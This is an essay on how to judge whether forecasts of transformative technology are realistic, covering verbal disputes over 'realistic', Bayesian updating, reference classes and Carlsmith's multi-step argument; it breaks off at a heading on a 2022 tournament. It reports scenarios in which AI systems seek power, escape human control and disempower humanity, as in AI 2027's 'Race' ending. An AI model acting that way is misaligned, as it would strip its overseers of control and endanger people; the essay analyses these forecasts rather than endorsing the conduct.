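# Judging Which Forecasts of Transformative Technology Are Realistic

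## What does it mean to call a forecast realistic?

Technological forecasting is predicting what people will be able to build, by when, and with what effects. Much of it concerns small matters, such as next year's price of solar panels, but some concerns transformative technology, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. People have made forecasts of this kind about nuclear energy, fusion power, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Well-informed people have often disagreed about whether a given forecast was realistic or a product of fantasy or panic.

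In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, released *AI 2027*, which was judged both realistic and unrealistic within weeks. It is a month-by-month story about an invented company whose AI systems take over more and more of the work of AI research. In late 2027 they are making a year's worth of progress every week and threaten to slip out of human control. The story then splits into two endings, "Race", in which the machines win and humanity dies, and "Slowdown", in which things go better. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a personal essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls "Race" the only realistic path of the two. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the text "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He puts the chance of its ending at practically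 zero and worries that such stories, by stoking fear, speed up the race they warn against.

Other readers took one side or a position in between. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a New York Times columnist that the forecast did not seem to be based on scientific evidence. The columnist, whose piece also ran as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), expected powerful AI soon but doubted that progress would be as smooth as the story describes. The reviewer in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended reading the text as both a step-by-step forecast and speculative fiction.

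Marcus and the MIRI author both know the field, and both want more done about the dangers of AI. They could disagree for several reasons. One of them may have misjudged the future. They may mean different things by "realistic" and "fiction", or have read the text with different assumptions about how technology develops. One may fear a missed warning and the other a false alarm. Evidence can correct a misjudgement but can't resolve a confusion over words, so we need to clarify what "realistic" means before we can say whether such disagreements are a real problem of knowledge.

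### Forecasts, scenarios and credences

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated time, ideally with a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 15% chance that a fusion plant will supply a public grid for a whole year before 2040. That figure is the forecaster's credence, which is their degree of belief in the claim, expressed as a probability. A scenario describes one way the future might go, without claiming that it will.

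The forecasts that get the most attention come from domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert knows the subject, as a plasma physicist knows fusion. A superforecaster is a generalist who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which mostly asked short-range questions, and who may know little about the subject.

*AI 2027* is hard to classify as either a forecast or a scenario. Its summary, as copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a scenario and also the team's best guess. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project adds that its members' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level machine intelligence) is somewhat later than the story's, and that the story shows roughly their mode. The mode is the single most likely date, while the median is the date with even odds on either side of it. The two can be years apart. An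 essay by a MIRI author found that AGI forecasts on the sites Metaculus and Manifold at the time peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median in 2031. The essay explains that shocks such as wars, tariffs or firm regulation can delay a technology by much more than lucky breaks can speed it up. A story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out these shocks, so its timeline is too short.

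The MIRI author concedes that the scenario is unrealistically smooth, but uses "realistic" in two senses. Adding a few strange upheavals would make the scenario more realistic in the sense that it would better resemble the way events usually go, because history is full of such upheavals. It would also make the scenario less realistic in the sense that this exact course of events would be less probable, because those particular upheavals probably won't happen.

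Marcus's near-zero figure is an example of that last use. He supposes that the story needs eight developments to arrive on time, gives each a 5% chance, which he thinks is generous, and treats them as independent. Multiplying the eight chances gives about 4 in 100 billion. The result is that small mostly because he assumes independence. If the first development has a 5% chance but each later one has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have arrived, the product is about 1 in 2,600, ten million times larger. Both figures estimate the chance that everything in the story will happen on schedule, which the MIRI author doesn't expect either. A reader can think that AI will probably escape human control by 2035 and still give this particular route a tiny probability.

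### From possible to probable

People use "realistic" for most of the several distinct claims that lie between "nothing forbids it" and "it will probably happen". In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann arranges these claims as a ladder, where each rung adds a requirement to the one below. The examples here are his, except in the last row, where he speaks only in general terms.

| Rung | What it demands | Meets the demand | Fails it |
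|---|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | No contradiction | Time travel; a perpetual-motion machine | A circle with corners |
| Physically possible | No conflict with the laws of nature | Time travel; a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan | A perpetual-motion machine |
| Technically possible | No conflict with human capability or conditions on the planet | A hydrogen economy | Time travel; the mountain of gold |
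| Feasible | It serves its purpose and fits existing infrastructure, time, money, law and public acceptance | Horse-drawn buses | A tunnel under the Atlantic |
| Plausible | People can imagine it easily and would not be terribly surprised by it | Dimming sunlight to cool the planet, for the experts who assess that option | Horse-drawn buses today |
| Probable | A probability high enough to call it likely | Growth of world population over the next year | A hazard with a very small estimated chance |

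For the levels up to "feasible" in Nordmann's ranking, the test is whether a claim conflicts with logic, nature, human abilities, or the constraints of the world at hand. A "plausible" claim needs an intelligible story, and a "probable" one needs support from experience. Just below "probable", Nordmann places everything that people can give a probability to, high or low. At the top he puts what actually happens, which includes much that had seemed implausible but nothing that was impossible.

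People who use different standards for "realistic" can contradict each other while agreeing about the facts. An engineer might call fusion power by 2040 realistic, meaning that no law of nature or missing human capability stands in the way. The manager of an electricity company might call it unrealistic, meaning that nobody will pay for it by then, and both may be right.

Nordmann expects "feasible" to be contentious in any concrete case, because it depends on how much of the present world one holds fixed. For example, people could disagree about whether an obstacle still counts if a law could change or a price could fall. His own example is open to the same sort of challenge. He denies that a hydrogen economy is feasible so long as making the hydrogen takes more energy than people can get out of it. But every store of energy gives back less than it took in, including the batteries that people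 already buy.

"Plausible" is unclear for a different reason. Nordmann treats it as another name for "seriously possible", and finds that "serious" mixes likelihood, consequence and concern. He points out that people do not judge plausibility the way risk analysts judge risk, by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, so that a very large harm makes up for a very small chance. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might conceivably create a black hole that destroys the Earth, but the idea remains implausible even though the stakes could hardly be higher.

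### Plausibility squared

The ladder requires a fixed world against which to test a claim, and forecasts of transformative technology rarely offer one. They start from a world that a breakthrough has changed and describe what would happen in it. The reader has to judge both how plausible it is that the present becomes that world and how plausible the described events would be in it. Nordmann calls this double judgement "plausibility squared".

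The changed world and the event predicted within it can differ in plausibility. If the police could read minds, arrests before the crime would be entirely plausible, but a world with mind-reading police is not. A climate catastrophe is plausible, but Nordmann finds it very implausible that people living through one would hang huge mirrors between the Earth and the sun. If both judgements were probabilities, we could multiply them. A 10% chance of the changed world and a 60% chance of the event within it give a 6% chance of the event, provided it can't happen any other way. Plausibility isn't expressed in numbers, so someone who says only that a scenario is plausible leaves the listener to guess whether they mean the world or the event within it.

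Part of the disagreement over *AI 2027* arises because critics are judging different parts of the story. When the MIRI author calls "Race" the only realistic path presented, the comparison is with "Slowdown", and both endings start from a world in which AI systems already do most AI research. Marcus disputes how the story reaches that world. He doubted that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, as the story required, and argued that everything after that point depended on it. A reader can share his doubt and still find "Race" the more believable ending. But the MIRI author also accepts the part Marcus disputes, and says that the story's outcome matches the best guess given in the essay, so this difference explains only part of their disagreement.

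Nordmann advises professionals either to spell out every way in which the assumed world differs from the present one or to avoid such judgements altogether. He says that to settle such a dispute, they should first reduce it to claims about trends in the present world. He adds that the people who will live in the changed world will have changed too, along with their expectations and values. Nobody today can judge from their perspective, and more data would not solve this problem.

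As a general rule, this would exclude most forecasts of transformative technology, since transformative technology by definition breaks with the present. A milder version keeps much of the benefit. Forecasters can give a separate probability for entering the new world and name early events that would show whether it is coming, as Marcus did when he picked out the research agents of late 2025. Nordmann also argues that a team assessing a scheme for reflecting sunlight has already treated it as feasible and easy to imagine, and should be ready to defend that claim.

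### How far the words stretch

Professional estimators have had this problem for decades. In March 1951, American intelligence officers warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what they had meant, and their answers were scattered from about 20% to 80%.

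Kent was shaken that the board had debated the text and agreed on it without noticing. With a colleague he drew up a table of odds, in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. He also barred adjectives before "possible", so that the word alone would signal that no odds could be given, and "serious possibility" would disappear. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that this gave language a false precision. By his own account, they and general inertia kept his table out of the official estimates.

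In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark measured how much intelligence analysts and policy staff differed in the percentages they attached to words like "probably". He asked 240 analysts to put a percentage on each of 41 expressions, and 63 policy officers answered a shorter questionnaire. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one. For "probably", 90% of the analysts' answers were that close. For "serious possibility", only 49% were, the answers had two separate peaks, and most of them ran from 25% to 95%. Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out collusion within offices, but collusion would have made the answers look more alike than they were.

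British analysts now use a fixed scale, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which divides probability into seven bands, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% and above). A "realistic possibility" lies between about 40% and just under 50%, so something realistic in this sense is always a little less likely than not, and a 30% chance is "unlikely". Analysts separately rate how solid the grounds for a judgement are, so that readers can distinguish a 45% based on thin information from one based on good information.

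The UK government used a different threshold to decide which dangers belonged in its National Security Risk Assessment, the list from which it plans for emergencies. According to an extract of the method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, a risk needed a "credible possibility" of occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. (The extract converts this to 0.00001%, which is too low by a factor of 100.) For attacks, credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability was enough if the country was vulnerable. Officials then had to describe a "challenging yet plausible" worst case for each risk on the list.

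So a danger could be credible to one part of the British state at a probability 40,000 times smaller than another part requires to call something a realistic possibility. The two standards are compatible because analysts use their phrase to tell ministers how likely something is, while planners use theirs to identify what is worth preparing for. Planners can reasonably set a low bar where the harm would be great. But a member of the public who sees both phrases in the news has no way to know that they mean different things.

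### Plausible, probable, surprising

Many scenario planners ask for plausible futures rather than probable ones because they expect the word "plausible" to free people's thinking from what has happened before. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, observed that the field requires every scenario to be plausible without agreeing on what plausibility means or how to apply it. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word frees people's thinking in this way.

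The researchers recruited 264 adults with university degrees through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces acting on two quantities, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median house price in the UK, along with the August 2021 values of 2,989 deaths and £264,244. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. A third of them had to give "surprising" values, a third "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones. The researchers measured the distance between each person's high and low values. They also varied whether the diagram was simple or complex, which made no detectable difference.

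That distance was much wider under "surprising". Averaged over the simple and complex diagrams, the house-price range was roughly £193,000 under "surprising", £91,000 under "plausible" and £76,000 under "probable". For deaths, the average ranges were about 25,000, 7,400 and 5,100, but answers under "surprising" varied so much that a few enormous ones probably account for much of the difference.

The gap between "plausible" and "probable" was small. It was not statistically significant for deaths. It was for house prices (p = 0.039), but only on a one-sided test; a two-sided test on the same data would give about 0.08. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand the two words in much the same way. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, since a sample of this size could easily fail to reveal a real but modest difference. A closing questionnaire also suggests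 that people partly distinguish the two words. Participants who had worked with "plausible" tended to group "likely to happen" with strong evidence and past occurrence, and to group a compelling story, sound causal links and the absence of obstacles separately.

The participants were not domain experts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise can take a group several days. The study also didn't test the word "realistic". Still, the result is relevant to how the public reads documents like *AI 2027*. Writers who present a future as merely plausible should expect many readers to think they are calling it likely, and to judge them by that claim when the date passes.

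### What a verdict of "realistic" reports

These cases suggest that someone who calls a forecast realistic may mean any of three things. They may have a particular probability in mind, as each of Kent's colleagues did when using the same two words. They may mean that the probability is above some threshold, such as the risk planners' 1 in 100,000. Their own estimate could then be anything above it, so a listener who doesn't know the threshold learns very little. Or they may mean that the forecast deserves time, money or worry. Nordmann notes that people who argue over plausibility are often trying to persuade each other of what is important enough to take seriously.

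People who call a forecast "panic" or "alarmist" are mostly expressing a view about how much attention it deserves. When Marcus complains that *AI 2027* encourages hawks in Washington and Beijing and serves as marketing for AI companies, he is describing its effect on readers. That complaint could be sound even if the forecast were likely to come true. A forecast can also deserve a great deal of attention even if we give it only a 5% chance of coming true. Marcus is close to that position on AI in general. He highly doubts that AGI will arrive within three years, says he cannot promise it won't within ten, and wants preparation to start now.

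### Testing for a verbal dispute

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about every movement but differ over whether "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, or passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Philosophers can test whether a dispute is about the world or only about a word by distinguishing the meanings, as here, and seeing whether any disagreement remains. In this case, none does.

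His procedure, the method of elimination, requires no definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its close synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about and whose resolution would help resolve the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was substantive, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. Two people who argue over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Two people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on everything else about it once they stop using "planet".

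Two people can assign a forecast the same probability and still disagree about whether to call it realistic. For example, a grid planner might call it unrealistic that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2050, while a research funder calls it realistic. They agree to stop using that word, along with "plausible", "credible" and "serious possibility", and find that they both put the probability at 10%. They also agree that a country shouldn't build its grid on the assumption that fusion will arrive, but should keep funding the research. They have no disagreement left, because he meant that people shouldn't rely on fusion and she meant that they shouldn't give up on it. If he wanted to cut the research budget and she wanted to double it, they would still disagree, but about how much money a 10% chance is worth. More evidence about fusion reactors wouldn't resolve that disagreement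 unless it moved one of them off 10%.

The opposite case is harder to spot because the two people appear to agree. Suppose two advisers tell a minister that a catastrophe from engineered viruses within twenty years is a realistic prospect, but one has 2% in mind and the other 60%. Chalmers allows for such cases, in which people agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently. If the advisers have to restate their views without the word "realistic", they will discover the 58-point gap, and probably a disagreement about how easily such viruses could be made and who would want to make them. In 1951, the members of Kent's board signed the same sentence with credences ranging from 20% to 80%, and they found out only because an outsider asked for a number.

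Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic, and it is somewhat hard to apply to forecasts. The parties may also have to drop the word that replaces "realistic". "AGI", for example, is notoriously vague, and the MIRI author warns that forecasts of AGI and forecasts of superhuman coders are not comparable, so the parties may have to name particular tasks instead. But they can't keep dropping words indefinitely. Someone who gives up "realistic", "plausible", "likely" and every other term for odds cannot state a difference in credence, and might do better to say which bets they would take.

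A verbal dispute can also be worth having. If only "credible" risks get onto a government's planning list, the meaning of "credible" decides what officials prepare for. A dispute also shouldn't be called merely verbal without good reason. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute really is merely verbal, it should be declared over. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that the charge carries a heavy burden of proof when made against careful philosophers. The same standard can apply to careful forecasters.

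Marcus and the MIRI author disagree about more than words. Their dispute would be somewhat less heated without the terms "realistic", "fiction" and "science", since neither expects events to follow the story step by step. But the MIRI author's median date for the loss of human control is around 2030 or 2031, while Marcus thinks that general intelligence will arrive years, if not decades, later than in the story, and that AI may never escape human control at all. They also disagree about the story's value. The MIRI author has been telling people to read it, while Marcus thinks that such stories speed up the race to build these systems.

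## How can people with the same evidence reach very different forecasts?

Two people who agree on what a forecast means, and on what "realistic" means, may still give the forecast very different probabilities, even if both have seen the evidence and reasoned well. Under the leading theory of how to learn from evidence, two careful people can read the same report and reach probabilities of 1% and 71%.

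### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule combines a starting point with a measure of how strong the new evidence is. The starting point is the prior, the credence a person has before taking in that evidence. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the forecast were true, divided by how probable it would be if the forecast were false. The rule is simplest when we write credences as odds, so that 20% becomes 1:4, or one chance for and four against. Then:

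*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a sceptic and an optimist consider the forecast that a fusion plant will supply a public grid before 2040. The sceptic starts at odds of 1:999, or 0.1%, and the optimist at 1:4, or 20%. A test reactor then runs for a month without a fault, and both agree that this is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The sceptic's odds become 10:999, or about 1%, and the optimist's become 10:4, or about 71%.

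Both forecasters updated correctly and agreed on how strong the evidence was. The optimist's odds were about 250 times the sceptic's both before and after the test. But the gap between their probabilities grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70, so anyone who saw only the probabilities would think the test had made them disagree more. More evidence of the same kind would narrow the gap. After three more independent results, each as strong as the first, the sceptic would be at about 91% and the optimist above 99.9%.

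People can also disagree about how to interpret a piece of evidence. Suppose a fusion company stops publishing its results. One observer gives the company a 40% chance of success and thinks silence is twice as likely if it has a working design to guard as if it has a failure to hide. Another gives it a 30% chance and thinks silence is twice as likely if it has a failure to hide. The first observer's forecast rises to 57% and the second's falls to 18%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to nearly 40.

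The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the same evidence can drive people's forecasts further apart even if they follow Bayes' rule perfectly. In one of their examples, two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 42% and 58%. After learning who won each party's primary, they move to 33% and 67%, because the first thought the party's nominee was the weaker of its two candidates and the second thought she was the strongest in the whole field. Evidence lowers the lower forecast and raises the higher one exactly when the person with the lower forecast thinks the evidence is less likely if the event happens than if it doesn't, and the other person thinks it is more likely. In another example, two people both start at 50% but end at 10% and 90% after seeing a single coin toss, because they disagree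 about a separate matter that the toss makes relevant.

### Base rates and reference classes

People can use Bayes' rule to revise a prior, but they have to get the prior from somewhere else. Forecasters often use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. A fusion plant, for example, is a new kind of power station, a very large engineering project, and a technology whose supporters have promised it before. Each of these classes has its own record of success, and forecasters can't tell from those records which class to use.

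Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they need a class of cases to count. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main accounts of probability, including the one that treats it as degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem. A person who starts from a degree of belief still has to decide which similarities between cases should guide it.

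The problem matters because base rates often correct errors in forecasts. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) drew on psychological research to argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Such people take the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details. Because they anchor on plans and scenarios, their predictions are too optimistic. Taking the outside view means judging a case by the base rate of similar cases. LessWrong's *Inside outside view* gives the example of a worker who can do a fifth of a project per day and so expects to finish in five days. The same worker might instead recall that every previous project was finished just before its deadline, and expect this one to take the full thirty days allowed.

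The two views can be combined by treating the base rate as the prior and the details as evidence. In McKinsey Quarterly, Daniel Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. We start from the average for women in her city, then adjust when we learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Kahneman also recalls a project of his own whose outcome a colleague forecast very accurately by comparing the team with others. He calls that accuracy a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds instead, claiming only that it gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

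That condition is easy to meet for a school project or a railway, but much harder for a transformative technology because so few earlier cases exist. Kahneman and Lovallo's finding also applies only partly, because they studied people who were too optimistic about their own plans, and someone who forecasts a catastrophe has no plan to complete.

### One technology, several starting points

Forecasts of AI can start from very different points. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked in *Forecasting transformative AI* how strong the case for AI forecasts has to be before people should take them seriously. He had in mind AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and he gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

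Many people find such figures too wild. Karnofsky suggests that they are usually looking at the question in a simple way that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google may have arguments that nobody can fault on the spot, but there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none come close. That gives us a prior, and we can then ask what makes this start-up different. Karnofsky looks for an equivalent prior for AI and finds several.

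Karnofsky puts the chance that this century is the most important one at 15–30%, depending on the sense of "important". Counting centuries gives a much lower figure. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if the future lasts as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 in all. Only one can be the most important, so a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

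Counting years of effort gives a far higher figure. An Open Philanthropy report considers what someone would forecast if they had been isolated since work on AI began in 1956 and knew only how much effort people had since put in and that they had not yet succeeded. The report adapts methods for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of days it has risen so far. The simplest is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* failures at 1 in *n* + 2. After 65 failed years, this gives about a 19% chance of success in the next 15, but after 2,000 failed years it gives less than 1%. Laplace's rule is too generous for a hard problem because it starts from even odds of success in the first year. The report's best guesses were 8% by 2036, with a range of 1–18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35%.

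People can reach opposite forecasts about economic growth depending on how much history they consider. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and compared with that record, the 100% annual growth that Karnofsky says advanced AI might cause looks absurd. But over all of economic history, growth has mostly accelerated, and a report that projected this acceleration forward predicted explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky sees good reasons not to rely too heavily on that projection.

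### Who bears the burden of proof?

Courts have rules about which side bears the burden of proof, but forecasting doesn't, so each side can claim that the burden falls on the other. We can at least use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be to move someone from a given prior to Karnofsky's credence.

| Starting point | Prior | Karnofsky's credence | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
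| All centuries, with a future as long as the past | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 that this one is the most important | 15–30% | About 180 to 43,000 |
| All centuries, with a future of billions of years | Below 1 in 10 million that this one is the most important | 15–30% | At least 1.8 million |
| Effort spent on AI up to 2021 | 20% for human-level AI by 2100 | About two-thirds | About 8 |

A few good pieces of evidence could produce a ratio of 8, but almost no argument about the future could produce a ratio of 1.8 million.

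Karnofsky rejects the most extreme of these priors. If civilisation has billions of years ahead, we are among the earliest people who will ever live, which makes it more likely that our time is unusually influential. For most of the past, there were also very few humans and hardly any technological progress. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own figures and that a burden of proof remains.

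His correction is sound, since a random draw from all centuries ignores undisputed facts. But those facts can count only once, so someone who uses the recent burst of technological progress to raise the prior can't use it again as evidence that AI will be transformative.

The remaining priors are still incompatible. Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that transformative AI, if it comes, will soon lead to a world in which humans are no longer the main force. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them could build a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation. If we apply both figures to the 20% that comes from counting years of effort, we get a 5% chance of a century that leads to such a civilisation, which is fifty times the 1 in 1,000 that comes from counting centuries. We couldn't decide which of the two to start from by collecting more data about AI. Karnofsky chose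 the comparisons, and he discloses that his organisation produced most of the reports behind them, so a critic could reasonably propose others.

### Arguments with many steps

People with similar priors can still disagree about the conclusion of a long argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke one such argument into six premises, all of which must hold by 2070. He gave each premise a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true.

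| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
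| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which means that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

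Small changes in the premises' figures can change the product a lot. If one reader raises each of the first five figures by ten percentage points, the result is 12%. If another lowers each by ten points, it is 1.8%. The two readers differ by twenty points on each of these premises, but one's estimate of the risk is more than six times the other's. Carlsmith's own estimates were similarly unstable. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

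Multiplying the probabilities of many steps may also bias the answer downward, an objection to the method that Carlsmith associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". This could happen for three reasons. First, people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they give the later ones too little credence. Second, they are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so the answer shrinks as the argument gets longer. Someone who gives every step 80% will reach 26% after six steps, but 7% if each of those steps is split in two. Third, the conclusion may come true by a route that the premises leave out.

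Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his product as a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six premises. To the other two he replies that a short argument can also bias the estimate, by hiding how many conditions the conclusion depends on. Some events do depend on many conditions, and a flaw in one method of estimation doesn't show that another is better. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because, as he more or less concedes, he already knew the six-premise answer and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

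Carlsmith's procedure avoids the worst mistake in Marcus's calculation about *AI 2027*, which was to treat eight developments as independent. But asking for conditional credences only helps if people can give them, and nobody has experience of a world in which his first four premises are true.

A reader can also accept every premise and still distrust the argument as a whole. Carlsmith has two such doubts. He suspects that visions of the future of this kind usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. Under Bayes' rule, how far the argument should move a reader depends on how often people produce one this persuasive for a false conclusion. If such arguments are ten times as likely to appear for true conclusions as for false ones, a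 reader who starts at 20% should move to 71%. If they are only twice as likely, because clever people can make a good case for almost anything, the same reader should move only to 33%.

### Does the evidence permit more than one answer?

The sceptic and the optimist both followed Bayes' rule, but one of them may still have been irrational, because their starting probability may have been unreasonable. Philosophers who defend uniqueness hold that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any claim, while permissivists hold that it sometimes permits several.

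Roger White argued for uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. White asks why the juror should then weigh the evidence instead of taking a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, yet nobody thinks the pill is a good way to find out who committed the crime. A permissivist can answer that a juror who weighs the evidence by standards she has reason to trust isn't choosing at random, even if another juror has reason to trust different standards. Brueckner and Bundy reconstruct White's arguments in *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* (2012) and conclude that they fail.

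White argued against an extreme view, on which the same evidence could make it rational to believe something or to believe the opposite. A permissivist about forecasts could hold a much milder view, such as that the evidence on fusion permits any credence between 10% and 20%, but would then need to explain why the range ends where it does. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support*, a recent defence of uniqueness, argues more generally that permissivists have concentrated on finding counterexamples and have not explained how far the permission extends. Without such an explanation, they can't tell us whether 1% and 71% are both acceptable.

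Defenders of uniqueness face a similar problem, because they need a correct prior. One old proposal is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities when nothing favours one over another. But the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities, which is the reference class problem again. Spreading credence evenly over centuries gives this century a very small share, while spreading it evenly over units of research effort gives the coming decades a large one, because so much of that effort is recent or still to come.

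The two positions differ less in practice for forecasters than they might seem to. Even if there is a single rational credence for fusion by 2040, nobody has a procedure for calculating it that other experts have to accept. On the single-credence view, if two forecasters disagree, at least one of them would have made a mistake, but the disagreement wouldn't show which. On the permissive view, it may be that neither has, and that would affect how each should respond to the other.

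### When shared evidence brings people together

The standard Bayesian reply to the worry that everything depends on the prior is that the prior stops mattering with enough shared evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962. It concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of data and revise their credences by Bayes' rule. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, each can be certain in advance that their predictions will converge about every event in the rest of the stream, not just the next observation.

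In a worked example from QuantEcon's online economics course, *Merging of Opinions*, a sceptic initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 simulated tosses, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 63.5% and 64.7%. Their forecasts converged more slowly for more complicated events. Their largest disagreement about anything that might happen in the rest of the sequence fell from 99 percentage points to 23. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias like this one.)

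Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, paraphrase the condition about possibility as agreement on "what events are possible". The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is exactly fair, while another is certain that it lands heads exactly 60% of the time. Both allow that any finite run of tosses could happen, but each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects. They will disagree forever, because each gives the other's view a prior of zero, and in odds form zero stays at zero whatever number we multiply it by. Likewise, no evidence can move someone who gives no credence at all to machines ever doing original science.

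Nielsen and Stewart call the condition "heavy-handed" and prove that, under a milder one, even unlimited shared evidence lets the two people be certain only that they will either reach agreement or polarise. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that a finite amount of evidence, which is all anyone has, will bring them any closer.

Forecasts of transformative technology provide very little of the evidence the theorem requires, because a technology first arrives only once, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. The theorem also gives no deadline, so two people who will eventually agree might still be far apart in 2040. They can watch more frequent events, such as test results, prices and missed targets, which help if both sides agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise, the same results can push them further apart, as the fusion company's silence did.

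In the coin example, the gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts for the next toss is 7/(n + 9) after n tosses. It starts at 78 percentage points, falls to 24 after twenty tosses and reaches about 1 after 600. Human societies have been through perhaps two changes on the scale of the industrial revolution (the spread of farming and industrialisation itself), and after two tosses the sceptic and the optimist are still 64 points apart.

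## What happens when forecasters who disagree argue it out?

A few months of discussion should bring two forecasters closer if they are far apart because one knows facts or arguments that the other has never met. If they started from different priors or trust different kinds of argument, even a year of discussion may not change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast, has run two experiments that help to distinguish these cases. A 2022 tournament covered several threats to human survival, and a smaller 2023 project covered only AI, the subject on which the tournament's participants had disagreed most.

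### The 2022 tournament

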